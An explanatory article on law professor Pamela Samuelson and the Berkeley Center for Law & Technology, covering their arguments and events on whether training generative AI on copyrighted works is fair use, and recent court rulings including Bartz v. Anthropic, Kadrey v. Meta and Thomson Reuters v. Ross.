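# Pamela Samuelson and the Berkeley Center for Law and Technology on generative AI and copyright

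## Who is Pamela Samuelson, and what has her Berkeley center done on the AI copyright lawsuits?

Pamela Samuelson is an American law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who works on copyright and new technology. Since 2023 she has written and lectured widely on generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT and Stable Diffusion that produce text, images or music on request. Developers train these systems by copying very large numbers of works, many of them under copyright, and analyzing the copies to set a model's parameters. Authors, artists and publishers have sued many of the developers in US courts, and the developers' main defense is fair use, which permits some unlicensed uses of copyrighted works. Samuelson has argued that training can be fair use, including in a 2023 article in *Science*.

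Samuelson holds a chair at Berkeley Law, belongs to the faculty of Berkeley's School of Information and co-directs the Berkeley Center for Law & Technology (BCLT), according to Stanford Law School's *Pam Samuelson*, a conference biography. She also co-founded Authors Alliance, a nonprofit for authors who want to share their work broadly. The historian Carla Hesse succeeded her as board president in May 2021 (Authors Alliance, 2021), though she is still described as its chair in some biographies. Authors Alliance's *About Us* lists her as an ordinary board member. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, once announced her as its new chair, after nearly 20 years on the board. Gigi Sohn is now chair, and EFF lists Samuelson as a board member.

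Rights holders know Samuelson as an opponent. *Copyright and AI*, an article from RightsTech, a forum for the rights business, calls her a "vocal skeptic of expansive views of copyright protections." It also mentions her part in the American Law Institute's restatement of copyright law, a summary meant to guide judges, which many in the industry dislike. But RightsTech invited her to give the keynote at its AI summit in February 2024, and advertised her as an advocate for treating AI training as fair use.

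### Copyright and fair use in outline

Samuelson (2023), in *Generative AI Meets Copyright Law*, explained to a class of Berkeley computing students that copyright attaches automatically to any original work fixed in a tangible form. A Reddit post or a holiday photograph qualifies as readily as a novel. The author, or whoever buys the rights, controls reproduction, distribution, public performance and display, and the making of derivative works, which adapt an earlier work and take a substantial amount of its original expression. These rights last for the author's life plus 70 years, or for 95 years from publication if a company owned them from the start.

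Copyright covers expression, such as the melody of a song, the words of a poem, lines of source code, a well-developed character, or a detailed sequence of events in a play. It does not cover a work's ideas, facts, methods, formulas, subject, genre or style. Samuelson's example for her students was a dispute between two engineering professors at Northwestern University, Ho and Taflove. Ho had developed a mathematical model of how electrons behave. A doctoral student moved from Ho's group to Taflove's, and the student and Taflove then published the model with equations, figures and text from Ho's writings. A journal rejected Ho's own paper because theirs had come out first. Ho lost the copyright case because the model was an idea, and the equations, figures and text were the only practical ways to express it. Copyright also protects some works more than others. A painting is nearly all expression,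 while a computer program or a compilation of facts contains much that anyone may use.

Fair use limits all of the owner's rights. Courts decide whether a use is fair by weighing four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is transformative, meaning that it has a further purpose or different character from the original;
- the nature of the copyrighted work, since creative works get more protection than factual ones;
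- the amount and importance of what the user took;
- the market effect, meaning the harm to the market for, or value of, the original.

### Three questions and a hundred lawsuits

Samuelson divides the AI litigation into three questions. Does a developer infringe by copying works to use as training data? Are a system's outputs infringing derivative works of its training data? And does a developer violate section 1202 of the copyright statute by removing copyright management information, such as an author's name or a copyright notice?

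These claims require different proof. Developers generally concede that they copied works for training, so the dispute over training is about fair use. To show that an output infringes, the plaintiff must prove that its expression is substantially similar to protected expression in the earlier work, not just that it somehow derives from that work. Under section 1202, the plaintiff must show that the defendant deliberately removed copyright management information, knowing that this might facilitate infringement. Damages under that section are $2,500 to $25,000 per violation, from which the plaintiffs in one early case estimated a total of $9 billion. In October 2023 Samuelson told her students that she found neither the derivative work claims nor the section 1202 claims persuasive, and that training was the issue of greatest concern. Two years later, in a talk printed in the American Academy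 of Arts and Sciences' *Generative AI Is Terrific, But Is It Really Legal?* (2026), she still called the training claims "the big kahuna".

Stability AI, which developed the image generator Stable Diffusion, was among the first companies to be sued. Getty Images, a stock photography agency, accused it of training on 12 million Getty pictures. The artist Sarah Andersen sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt on behalf of a class of visual artists, arguing that the training copies were illegal and that every output was an infringing derivative work. (In a class action, a few named plaintiffs sue for everyone with the same injury, if the court certifies the class.) In another early suit, four anonymous programmers sued over Copilot, a GitHub coding assistant that runs on an OpenAI model trained on billions of lines of open source code. They alleged breach of open source licenses and violations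 of section 1202, and theirs was the complaint with the $9 billion estimate.

Book authors then sued OpenAI over ChatGPT. The comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelist Paul Tremblay led class actions, and the Authors Guild, a writers' organization, brought another. Similar suits named Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet. The New York Times later sued OpenAI too, and Samuelson called its complaint the most powerful so far at the RightsTech summit. The newspaper already sold access to its archive for text and data mining and had been negotiating a license with OpenAI, so it had better evidence of harm to a real market than most plaintiffs had. In 2025 Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued Midjourney and the Chinese developer MiniMax.

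The plaintiffs object that developers used their works without permission, payment or credit. They also say that those works made the systems as good as they are, and that the systems now compete with the people who made the works while large corporations collect the profits. An Authors Guild survey that Samuelson cited in 2023 found that 90% of authors thought AI companies should pay. She reports these complaints fully in her talks, although she tends to begin with the class action lawyers' interest in fees. She said the lawyers could receive $375 million from the $1.5 billion settlement between book authors and Anthropic, the developer of Claude.

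The number of suits has grown quickly. RightsTech put it at 16 in February 2024, and Samuelson put it at thirty that November, according to the abstract of her talk in Stanford HAI's *Will Copyright Derail Generative AI Technologies?* (2024). On 7 November 2025 she told an audience at the University of Colorado that there had been 56 when she wrote her slides three days earlier and that there were now 59 (transcript in Silicon Flatirons' *AI and the Future of Copyright Politics*, 2026). Authors Alliance's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) gives the same total and says 20 of the suits were new that year. Harvard Magazine's *Is Copyright Law the Wrong Weapon Against AI?* gave a figure of more than 70 in 2026. The latest count is more than one hundred pending suits, from Lemley and Cooper's *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (2026), for which they consulted two online trackers in late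 August. These figures don't all use the same tracker or definition, so the rate of growth is approximate. Lemley and Cooper report that most of the suits still challenge training, but an increasing number allege that outputs infringe.

### What the center has done

The Berkeley Center for Law & Technology (BCLT) is a research and teaching center within Berkeley Law. It was about 25 years old at the time of its *BCLT Annual Bulletin 2019-20*. The center's undated *BCLT Faculty* lists the school's 18 full-time law and technology professors, including Samuelson, as its directors. On the AI lawsuits, the center has mostly convened events, three of which stand out.

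On 13 November 2023 the center held an online roundtable about the US Copyright Office's inquiry into AI. The Office, which advises Congress, had asked the public about training, transparency and outputs, and had received more than 10,000 comments. The roundtable took place two weeks after the deadline for first comments and two weeks before the deadline for replies (Munger, Tolles & Olson, 2023). The law firm's announcement said that one of its partners, Miriam Kim, would moderate. The center's staff list in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal (2024) also names her as practitioner fellow for generative AI. Another law firm, Morrison Foerster, gave advance notice that the guests would be Stability AI, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Adobe, the games company Roblox and the Copyright Alliance, a nonprofit that advocates on copyright policy.

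The notices list the participants but do not report the discussion. Some of the participants, however, had just submitted written comments to the Office, including Copyright Alliance (2023) and Authors Alliance (2023), whose lawyer Rachel Brooke was to be a panelist. Authors Alliance argued that training is fair use, and that courts assessing market effect should consider only the market for the work in dispute, not the markets for the author's other works or for similar works by others. It opposed new legislation for the time being. It also opposed a licensing scheme for training data, because the datasets are so large and many owners are impossible to find.

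On 26 September 2024, a panel on the copyright cases opened the second day of the Berkeley Law AI Institute, an annual course that BCLT co-hosts with the school's executive education program. Joe Gratz, a lawyer for OpenAI who said he was speaking for himself, told the audience that most cases were still at the pleading stage, according to Law360's *Attys Worry OpenAI IP Row Will Drag On Amid AI Policy Push* (2024). He thought the judges in New York and California were unlikely to rule quickly on a question so dependent on facts. Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, agreed and worried that everyone would be developing AI for years with the litigation unresolved. She compared the cases with Viacom's suit against YouTube, in which she argued that delay had helped YouTube because the public had grown used to the site by the time the case reached the appeals court. Two California judges ruled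 on fair use nine months after the panel, in June 2025, though many other cases remained undecided. Law360 quoted no lawyer on the panel for the authors who are suing.

The largest event was the 29th annual spring symposium, which BCLT and the Berkeley Technology Law Journal held on 16 and 17 April 2026 to mark fifty years of the Copyright Act of 1976, the statute behind all of these lawsuits. Columbia Law School's Kernochan Center co-sponsored it, and the speakers included judges from two federal appeals courts and Shira Perlmutter, the 14th Register of Copyrights. Columbia hosted a second half on 23 and 24 October, about institutions such as Congress and the Copyright Office. Both halves covered new technologies, and Kernochan Center (2026) describes AI as the most pressing of them. Rebecca Tushnet of Harvard Law School, who spoke at Berkeley, published running notes that summarize several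 sessions but are not a transcript.

Jessica Litman of the University of Michigan told the opening panel that the drafters of the 1976 Act had expected computers to remain niche devices for scientists and students. She said they saw unlicensed personal copying as a continuing annoyance and wrote no instruction on contributory infringement, the liability of those who help others to infringe. She also warned that the drafters' intent is of limited use for deciding what the statute means today (Tushnet, 2026, *29th Annual BTLJ-BCLT Spring Symposium*).

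That gap came up again in the session on enforcement. The Supreme Court had recently held in a case between Sony and the internet provider Cox that contributory infringement requires intent, which a plaintiff can show only through inducement or a service tailored to infringement. Laura Heymann of William & Mary Law School said that responsibility for infringing AI outputs would be a key question and that the Court's opinion gave little help with it. Samuelson, speaking from the floor, traced part of the confusion to an earlier ruling on the file-sharing company Grokster, in which the Court had treated inducement as a part of contributory infringement although patent law keeps the two separate. Christopher Sprigman of New York University doubted that copyright was the right tool and said that labor law, products liability or tax law might matter more for AI (Tushnet, 2026, *Panel 3*).

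Daniel Gervais of Vanderbilt and Matthew Sag of Emory had the fullest exchange on training, the closest thing to a debate between the two sides in the accounts of the center's events. Gervais argued for licensing. He said an exclusive right is worth little if arranging a license costs more than the license is worth, and that American law has repeatedly created mechanisms to lower that cost. One example is the Copyright Clearance Center, which sells permission to photocopy articles. It had modest success until 1994, when an appeals court held that systematic copying of journal articles at the oil company Texaco was not fair use. Gervais accepted that AI's scale and reach across borders strain every existing scheme, but thought voluntary licenses could begin to fill the gap before any legislation. He advised against a levy on the technology because Congress had tried one on digital audio recorders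 and blank media, and the market soon moved on to other devices.

Sag began with the printing press, arguing that copyright restricts copying because a copy normally reaches a reader, whereas search engines, plagiarism detectors and AI training make copies that nobody reads. He proposed amending the fair use provision to recognize such copying as highly transformative, while leaving courts free to weigh the other factors. He thought licensing could not work as a general solution. The music collecting society ASCAP is efficient partly because it sends no checks for less than $100, but a scheme for training data would owe money to everyone who had ever posted on social media, with no way to trace which works had mattered. He considered that effectively a tax. Sag conceded that generative AI can compete with human authors, which, he said, "changes the politics entirely, if not the law". Tushnet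 (2026) reports in *Panel 6* that Litman suggested he drop the word "transformative" from his proposal because it attracts unnecessary opposition.

The center takes no side in the accounts of these events, and its guests have included both OpenAI and the Copyright Alliance. But two of its co-directors, Samuelson and Molly Van Houweling, sit on the board of Authors Alliance, which opposes the rights holders on training. Samuelson has presented her views on the lawsuits mainly at other institutions' events. Even her April 2023 lecture on the Berkeley campus, which appears in CITRIS's *Pamela Samuelson on Generative AI and Copyright*, was for two of the university's technology research groups. In an October 2023 talk she urged AI researchers to send comments to the Copyright Office, and in another in November 2025 she said she had encouraged nonprofit researchers to consider filing a brief to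 tell judges how a broad ruling against fair use might affect them.

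## Why does Samuelson think training on copyrighted works can be fair use?

Samuelson makes two main arguments that training can be fair use, though she does not think it always is. The first is that training extracts facts about works, which copyright does not protect, and that the copying needed to extract them resembles copying that courts have excused before. She set out this argument in *Science* in July 2023. The second is that courts facing a new technology have usually wanted evidence that it harms the market for the works, and she expected most of the plaintiffs suing AI developers to have trouble producing any. She developed this argument in a lecture at UCLA in November 2023, which became a law review article.

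### What training takes from a work

Samuelson's main example in *Science* was two lawsuits against Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, one by Getty Images and one by visual artists. She describes training as a process that starts by breaking works into small components called tokens. The developer's software then analyzes the tokens for statistical correlations, meaning which ones tend to follow or appear near others, how often, and in what contexts. She regards these correlations as facts about the works.

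Copyright leaves facts free for anyone to use, along with stock elements common to a type of work and ideas that can be expressed in only a few ways. Someone who photographs cats, for example, gets no rights over cats' noses and facial expressions. Authors also don't own the conclusions a careful reader might draw about how books like theirs are constructed, and Samuelson treats a model's correlations the same way. In her October 2023 lecture to computing students, she said that developers treat documents as "bags of words" and have little interest in their expression.

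A developer still has to copy the works, at least temporarily, to extract the facts. LAION, a German nonprofit, had compiled 5.85 billion links to online images with text descriptions, and Stability trained on 600 million of the images, which LAION had selected for visual appeal. Samuelson thought LAION had very likely acted lawfully, since European Union law lets nonprofit research organizations copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Companies may do this too, unless the copyright owner opts out. But Stability faced claims in the United States over its own copies, and it would need fair use to defend against them.

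### Stable Diffusion and the four factors

Stability had not yet presented its main defenses when Samuelson wrote, so she predicted what each side would argue.

On the purpose of the use, the plaintiffs could argue that Stability copied their images for profit and did nothing transformative with the copies. Courts have given transformative uses considerable weight since the Supreme Court decided *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), which concerned 2 Live Crew's rap parody of a Roy Orbison song. The plaintiffs could also cite *Warhol v. Goldsmith*, which the Court decided two months before her article appeared. After that ruling, it is no longer enough for a use to add new meaning or a new message. Courts give more weight to whether its purpose differs from the original's and how commercial it is.

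Stability would argue that analyzing pictures to build a model is a very different purpose from the artists' purpose in publishing them. Samuelson thought two precedents supported this argument. In *Authors Guild v. Google*, an appeals court held that Google made fair use of millions of library books when it scanned them, indexed their contents and showed short snippets in search results, even though Google is a commercial company. In *Field v. Google*, a court excused Google for storing copies of pages from an author's website.

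The nature of the works favors the plaintiffs, because visual art is at the core of what copyright protects, while Google had scanned mostly old library books of every kind. Samuelson replied that this factor often matters little, and that the artists had put their pictures on the open internet, as Field had done with his writing. Her second point is limited, because artists keep the copyright in pictures they post.

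Stability had copied many millions of entire images. When courts consider the amount taken, they usually ask whether a transformative purpose required that much copying. Google had to copy whole books to index them, and Samuelson expected Stability to argue that training likewise required copying whole images. This argument works only if the court has already accepted that training is transformative.

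The plaintiffs' cases differed most on market effect. Getty already sold licenses for AI training on its photographs, so it could argue that Stability had used them without paying the going rate. Samuelson thought the artists had a weaker claim because Stability could not have obtained a license from a whole class of artists, most of whom it had no way to deal with. In February 2024 she told RightsTech that Universal Music, like the New York Times, had better prospects than most plaintiffs because it ran a licensing program.

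Samuelson thinks even an existing licensing market does not decide a fair use case. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), Oracle complained of lost license fees after Google used parts of the Java programming interface in its Android phone software. The Supreme Court weighed those fees against the public benefit, which included the millions of programs developers wrote for Android. Stability could similarly point to the hundreds of millions of creative uses people had made of Stable Diffusion.

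Competition from the outputs was the harder problem. In the Understanding AI article *Copyright lawsuits pose a serious threat to generative AI*, the Cornell legal scholar James Grimmelmann said he was "more unsettled than I've ever been" about whether training is fair when outputs could compete with the works behind them. Samuelson relied on *Sega v. Accolade* to answer this concern. Accolade copied Sega's software to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's platform, and those games then competed with Sega's. The appeals court found that the copying was fair use and said copyright is supposed to encourage competition between noninfringing works. Samuelson thought *Warhol* was different because Warhol's print closely resembled Lynn Goldsmith's photograph of the musician Prince, and both competed for magazine licenses.

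However, Accolade's defense in *Sega* would have been at risk if it had copied the software to appropriate Sega's expression. Samuelson accepted that infringing outputs could likewise defeat Stability's defense, though she expected such outputs to be unusual.

Samuelson wrote that Stability "seemingly has a reasonable chance of prevailing" on the copyright claims. She warned that if it lost, only systems trained on licensed or public domain works might be lawful in the United States, and developers might move to countries such as Israel, whose Ministry of Justice had endorsed training as fair use.

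Samuelson also chose a relatively difficult example in Stable Diffusion. In the October 2023 lecture, she thought courts might be more favorable to language models, because they abstract more from their training data, and to coding assistants, because software is functional. Two years later she still made this distinction, telling the Silicon Flatirons audience in Colorado that visual artists are more at risk of market harm than programmers who had put their source code on GitHub for free. She said it is probably wrong to call all training fair or all of it unfair.

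### What older disputes show about harm

Samuelson's UCLA article, *Fair Use Defenses in Disruptive Technology Cases*, starts from the view that the AI lawsuits will probably be decided on market effect, and traces how courts and Congress have dealt with claims of harm since the 1970s. She covered the same history in her November 2025 Colorado keynote, which began with a 1982 complaint by David Ladd, then the Register of Copyrights. Ladd said photocopiers, video recorders and home audio taping were devastating the copyright industries, and he objected to the idea that owners should have to prove the harm. Samuelson hears the same assumption in the AI cases, that a lot of copying must mean a lot of harm.

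The courts did not accept that assumption about photocopying. The publisher Williams & Wilkins sued the US government because librarians at the National Institutes of Health were copying its journal articles for researchers. An appeals court found fair use by four votes to three. The Supreme Court then split four to four, which left the decision in place. Later in the 1970s, a national commission studied the question and saw no need for compulsory licensing, because it found that publishers were doing fine.

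Universal sued Sony over the Betamax recorder, and in 1984 the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that recording a television program to watch later is fair use. About five million American households had recorders by then, so people were making a great many copies. In the Google Books case, the Authors Guild argued that Google could have paid for licenses, but the courts found the claim too speculative. As Samuelson summarized the ruling for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, authors have no right to license the indexing of their books, and the snippets Google displayed were too scattered to discourage anyone from writing.

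Samuelson concludes that a plaintiff needs evidence of actual harm or of a meaningful likelihood of future harm. "Just making copies is not enough to say that there is harm," she said at the RightsTech summit. She thinks such evidence has been rare even in famous cases, and that the case against the file-sharing service Napster came closest to providing it because the court had real data to consider.

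Many plaintiffs say the harm is the license fee they did not receive. Samuelson objects that this is circular, because a developer owes a fee only if its use is not fair, which is what the court has to decide. Every unlicensed use involves an unpaid fee, so if unpaid fees always counted as harm, the market factor would weigh against every defendant. She told the Colorado audience that courts regard the argument as "kind of baloney". On her reading of the cases, no one has to buy a license just because the owner is willing to sell one or because others have bought one.

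Her own history also includes cases that went the other way. In the Texaco case, the licenses already on sale for photocopying counted against fair use. A copy shop that sold packs of course readings to students also lost. Unpaid fees can therefore count against fair use once there is a working market, which is why Getty's claim looked strong to her. Her argument also gets weaker as developers sign more licenses. In 2023 she raised a further difficulty, using the example of Reddit, which had just announced that it would charge for training on its users' posts, although it does not own the copyright in them. If a new market makes later copying unfair, later competitors have to pay for data when the first developers got theirs for free.

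In February 2024, Samuelson made a related argument about scale, saying that the impossibility of licensing every work would tip the balance toward fair use. If no licensing market can form, there may be none to harm. AAP (2023), the trade association for American publishers, had already criticized this kind of argument in comments to the Copyright Office, calling it "deeply ironic" that billion-dollar companies should complain about the cost of paying for the works they had built their systems on. By November 2025, Samuelson had some sympathy with that reaction. She said that a developer who expects to copy billions of works for free, when someone copying fewer would have to pay, is "not very, shall I say, persuasive".

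### Does training use authors' expression?

In *Generative AI*, the slides for the Colorado talk, Samuelson (2025) distinguishes training from most earlier technologies. Photocopiers, tape recorders and file-sharing services gave people copies to read, watch or listen to. She calls those copies consumptive, and they can replace a sale. Like Sag at the Berkeley symposium, she treats training copies differently, calling them non-expressive because the developer only analyzes them. This distinction would make training easier to defend than home taping, and more like Google Books. It also explains why the Internet Archive lost in court over lending digital copies of books, since its borrowers read them.

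Jacqueline Charlesworth, a former general counsel of the Copyright Office, rejects that distinction in *Generative AI's Illusory Case for Fair Use* (2025). She is responding to AI companies and scholars such as Sag and Mark Lemley, but her criticism applies equally to Samuelson's argument. She says the copying in the older cases served a function that had nothing to do with the works' expressive content. Google wanted to help people find books, and Accolade wanted its games to be compatible. Generative AI developers, she argues, want the expression itself, because they are building systems that produce more expression, some of which will compete with the originals.

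She cites Benjamin Sobel, who argued in 2017 that machine learning can extract value from how authors express their ideas, not just from the facts in their work. She also notes that Lemley and Bryan Casey, who generally defend training, had called fair use a "tougher" question when the aim is to produce a song in the style of Ariana Grande. Charlesworth believes that models keep encoded versions of the works they were trained on, which is a separate dispute. She concludes that all four fair use factors weigh against the developers, particularly now that a licensing market is growing, and that Congress should decide whether they deserve an exemption.

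Samuelson had anticipated part of this objection. She told her students in 2023 that Google's services helped people find authors' works, while Stable Diffusion helps them make competing images. In Colorado, a law teacher asked her why judges in the AI cases no longer seemed to care that Google Books had pointed readers to books they could buy. She answered that courts should distinguish between kinds of works and authors, but did not defend the comparison. An article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, also accepts that the theory of non-expressive use is "a little harder to apply" to generative AI than to search engines.

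Charlesworth has a good point about the precedents. Google Books involved analysis on a huge scale, but Google did not use it to produce new books. Accolade did produce competing games, but it needed only compatibility information from Sega's software. Neither court had to consider a defendant that copied creative works to generate more works of the same kind.

It is less clear that training therefore exploits expression in the legal sense. Copyright does not protect style or technique, and a novelist who learns to write dialogue by reading other novelists owes them nothing. Charlesworth replies that AI systems do not learn as people do. That may be true, but it does not explain why a pattern anyone may use becomes protected when software finds it. Samuelson's *Does Using In-Copyright Works as Training Data Infringe?*, a column in Communications of the ACM, reports that the first two judges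 to rule on training generative models partly agreed with both sides, finding that the purpose was highly transformative but also that the developers had chosen books for their expressiveness.

### Advice to the Copyright Office

Samuelson also submitted a comment to the Copyright Office's 2023 inquiry, with Sag and Christopher Sprigman, and described parts of it in an earlier Communications of the ACM column, *U.S. Copyright Office's Questions about Generative AI*. When she wrote the column, she had read fewer than 100 of the other comments and had found no consensus on any major issue. Even the Motion Picture Association, usually a strong defender of copyright, disagreed both with those who called all training infringement and with those who called all of it fair use.

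In the column she advised the Office not to take a position on fair use. Fair use decisions depend closely on the facts of each case, and she did not think the comments gave the Office enough information to make them. Disclosure and labeling were different, because only legislation could require them.

Samuelson and her co-authors saw four difficulties with requiring developers to keep detailed records of their training data. Researchers often rely on collections others have compiled, and may know only that a work was at a certain web address at a certain time. Tracing the title, owner and licensing history of each work would be expensive. It was unclear how much effort would satisfy the law, and collecting names might conflict with privacy rules in some countries.

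Samuelson wants plaintiffs to bring evidence of harm, which is awkward because, as she acknowledged, authors have trouble finding out whether a developer used their work at all. Sarah Silverman had to infer it from ChatGPT's detailed summary of her book, and could confirm it only by suing and obtaining OpenAI's records through the court.

The three scholars wanted any rule on labeling AI-generated content to serve a specific purpose. An iPhone portrait could count as AI-generated under some definitions, because an algorithm determines much of how it looks, but the scholars saw no reason to label every one. They said the public does need to know that a fake news photograph of the Pope in a white puffy jacket is fake, whatever tool someone used to make it.

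### Nonprofit researchers and unpaid authors

Almost all of the US lawsuits are against large technology companies, and Samuelson worries about what the rulings will mean for everyone else. Graduate students at Berkeley train their own models on copyrighted works as part of their education. She thinks they have a better fair use defense than OpenAI or Meta. The students' purpose is noncommercial, and the law favors research, scholarship and teaching. They are also unlikely to harm the market for the works, especially if they train on factual material.

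But judges may never hear this argument, because the companies have no incentive to propose a distinction that would count against them. Public hostility to big technology firms may also hurt their defenses, and a broad ruling against one of them could put researchers at risk too. The distinction might also be hard to apply, because LAION is a nonprofit but Stability used its dataset to build a commercial product.

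Samuelson sympathizes with authors as well as researchers. "As a matter of equity, the copyright plaintiffs have a point," she wrote on the last of her Colorado slides. Developers have spent huge sums on their systems and expect to make billions of dollars or more, yet have generally paid nothing to the authors whose works they use as raw material. She told the audience she did not think there was "a simple case either way".

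She does not conclude from this that copyright should protect authors from every loss AI causes them. In the panel discussion after her talk, she said that copyright "is not a jobs program" and cannot solve the wider problem of AI displacing workers, many of whom are neither authors nor artists. She finds collective licensing attractive as a way to pay authors, but does not see how to make it work.

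## How have her arguments fared in court?

In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled that training a language model on books was fair use, largely for reasons Samuelson had given. In September 2026 an appeals court ruled against a developer in a case about a legal search engine and rejected a point she had argued in a brief. A judge in New York is now considering fair use in a large group of cases against OpenAI.

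### Two rulings on books

In *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors sued over the copying of their books as training data. The developers asked for summary judgment, a ruling without trial for cases in which the material facts are not in dispute. Judge Alsup, who had the Anthropic case, considered three uses of the books separately. Judge Chhabria treated Meta's copying as a single use. The slides for Samuelson's Colorado talk set out which side each factor favored:

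| Factor | *Bartz*: training | *Bartz*: scanning purchased books | *Bartz*: keeping pirated books | *Kadrey*: training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Anthropic | Anthropic | Authors | Meta |
| Nature of the works | Authors | Authors | Authors | Authors |
| Amount taken | Anthropic | Anthropic | Authors | Meta |
| Market effect | Anthropic | Neutral | Authors | Meta |
| Result | Fair | Fair | Not fair | Fair |

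Alsup called training "quintessentially transformative" because building a model serves a very different purpose from an author's. Anthropic had to copy whole books to train its model, and he found that the model did not replace demand for them. He also accepted Anthropic's scanning of printed books, which it then threw away, because the company had paid for them and only changed their format. But Anthropic had also downloaded 7 million pirated books, and he held that keeping those in its library was not fair use. Anthropic settled before a trial on the pirated books.

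Chhabria also found training highly transformative. The authors claimed two kinds of market harm. The first was lost sales, but Meta showed that its filters stopped the model from reproducing large parts of their books. The second was lost license fees, but Chhabria held that the authors had no right to control a market for training licenses.

Much of this resembles the defense Samuelson had outlined for Stable Diffusion in 2023. Both judges accepted the copying of entire works because the purpose required it, and both found that the second factor favored the authors, though it did not change the result. On license fees they went further than she had. She had called the claim to lost fees circular, but she still thought Getty had a strong case because it already sold training licenses. If authors have no right to control that market, Getty's existing sales may not help it much. In a podcast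 interview (Rozenshtein and Samuelson 2025, *Scaling Laws*), she emphasized this part of Alsup's ruling. Two months later she told the Silicon Flatirons audience that she did not know whether it would survive an appeal.

The judges were less receptive to her view that developers care little about expression, since both found that the companies had chosen books for their expressiveness. Chhabria thought Meta's use of pirated books made no difference to its defense, while Alsup thought piracy was decisive for the books Anthropic had kept. Samuelson told Rozenshtein it was an exaggeration to say that pirated training data necessarily defeats a fair use defense, because the people who downloaded the books believed they were doing research and had no plan to sell copies. Piracy is hardly an issue for her main example in 2023, pictures that artists had posted on the open internet, but she said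 OpenAI had used pirated books too.

### Market dilution

Chhabria was most interested in market dilution, a theory of harm for which the authors had offered no evidence. The theory is that AI outputs harm authors by flooding the market with competing works, even when no output copies an existing work.

The phrase came from a US Copyright Office report on training, released in pre-publication form in May 2025. Samuelson had advised the Office in 2023 not to take a position on fair use. The report concluded that some training would be fair use and some would not, with research and educational uses more likely to qualify than commercial ones. The day after its release, President Trump fired Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, who has said the report's conclusions were the reason. Her challenge to the firing had reached the Supreme Court by November 2025, Samuelson told the Silicon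 Flatirons audience.

Samuelson explains Chhabria's reasoning with the example of someone who wants a book about mushrooms and asks Meta's Llama model to write one. The author of an existing mushroom book may lose a sale even if the two books share no wording. Chhabria called this indirect substitution and thought it could count as market harm even if the outputs were not substantially similar to the originals. He ruled for Meta because he had no evidence that it was happening. But he predicted that most developers would lose if plaintiffs could prove such dilution, which Samuelson took as an invitation to plaintiffs in other cases to amend their complaints. By her account, Alsup considered the theory "science fiction" and saw no harm unless the outputs were substantially similar to the books.

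Samuelson's view is closer to Alsup's. She told Rozenshtein that Chhabria was "speculating, speculating, speculating", and that it would be "completely weird" to treat an output as infringing when it takes only information and ideas from a book and puts them in other words. The second objection misses part of Chhabria's theory, which does not require the output to infringe. The developer has already copied the book and is asking the court to excuse that, so the court has to consider how the copying affects the book's market.

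Rozenshtein had a different difficulty, which Samuelson said she shared. He did not see why authors who have no right to the market for training licenses should have a right to be free of dilution. One answer is that these are different markets. A court that refuses to count unpaid training fees avoids a circular argument, but counting lost book sales is not circular, and those sales are the income that copyright is supposed to protect. This is the best case for the dilution theory, and the scale of AI strengthens it. A novelist who learns from other novelists might publish a book a year, while a model can produce any number of them. Rozenshtein also suggested that students might stop buying calculus textbooks if a chatbot could teach them calculus, which would leave little reason to write one.

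Samuelson's doubts about evidence are harder to answer. In Colorado she asked how anyone would work out which romance novelists an AI-generated romance had harmed, and said there was no empirical information to settle it. Another example came from her own center, BCLT, which used to commission conference logos from a visual art firm. She said generative AI now does a pretty good job of them. The firm may have lost work, but she did not know whether it would have a claim against the center, or for how much. She also thinks the theory overlooks an advantage human authors have. AI-generated works get no copyright, so it is hard to make much money selling them.

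By the fall of 2026 the dispute had moved to the OpenAI litigation, in which outside groups filed amicus briefs. Anna Kang of Authors Alliance compares them in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026). Entertainment unions quoted an early OpenAI employee who had predicted that genre novelists would worry more about being replaced on Amazon as the models improved. Authors Alliance replied that dilution is "ordinary competition" and that the fourth fair use factor covers only substitutes for protected expression. It also warned that a rule made for AI would not stay limited to AI. EFF argued, for example, that Julia Quinn, who wrote *Bridgerton*, has no right to keep noninfringing romance novels off the market, whether or not their writers used AI.

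These replies are persuasive, because copyright has never protected authors from rivals who learned from their books. Causation is also a problem. A model trained without one romance novelist's books could probably still write romance novels, so the harm to that novelist may have little to do with copying her work. This objection is weaker in a class action, where the plaintiffs represent a large share of the books a developer used, and it may not help a developer whose model could not write good novels without those books.

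### An appeals court rules on a search engine

The first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use concerned a much smaller product, as Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reports. Ross Intelligence, founded by three computer science students from the University of Toronto, built a search engine that answered plain-language legal questions with passages from judicial opinions. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, sued Ross for copying Westlaw's headnotes. Headnotes are short statements of the points of law in an opinion, which Westlaw's editors write and link to the relevant passages.

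The opinion, Montgomery-Reeves (2026), *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, describes how Ross used Westlaw's headnotes. Ross hired a company, LegalEase, to write about 25,000 training memos. Each memo posed a legal question and listed four to six passages from judicial opinions, labeled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers based their questions on thousands of headnotes, which gave them "an easy way" to frame a question. The "great" passage was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross trained its software on the memos to recognize which passages answer which questions. The search engine never displayed a headnote, and the opinions it quoted are free of copyright.

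Judge Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge handling *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* as a trial judge, first decided that the case needed a trial and then changed his mind. In February 2025 he held that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes and that its use was not fair. He found that the second and third fair use factors favored Ross but that purpose and market effect outweighed them, according to the law firm Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Another law firm, Ballard Spahr (2025), notes that he counted harm to a potential market for AI training data. Judges Alsup and Chhabria refused to count that kind of harm four months later.

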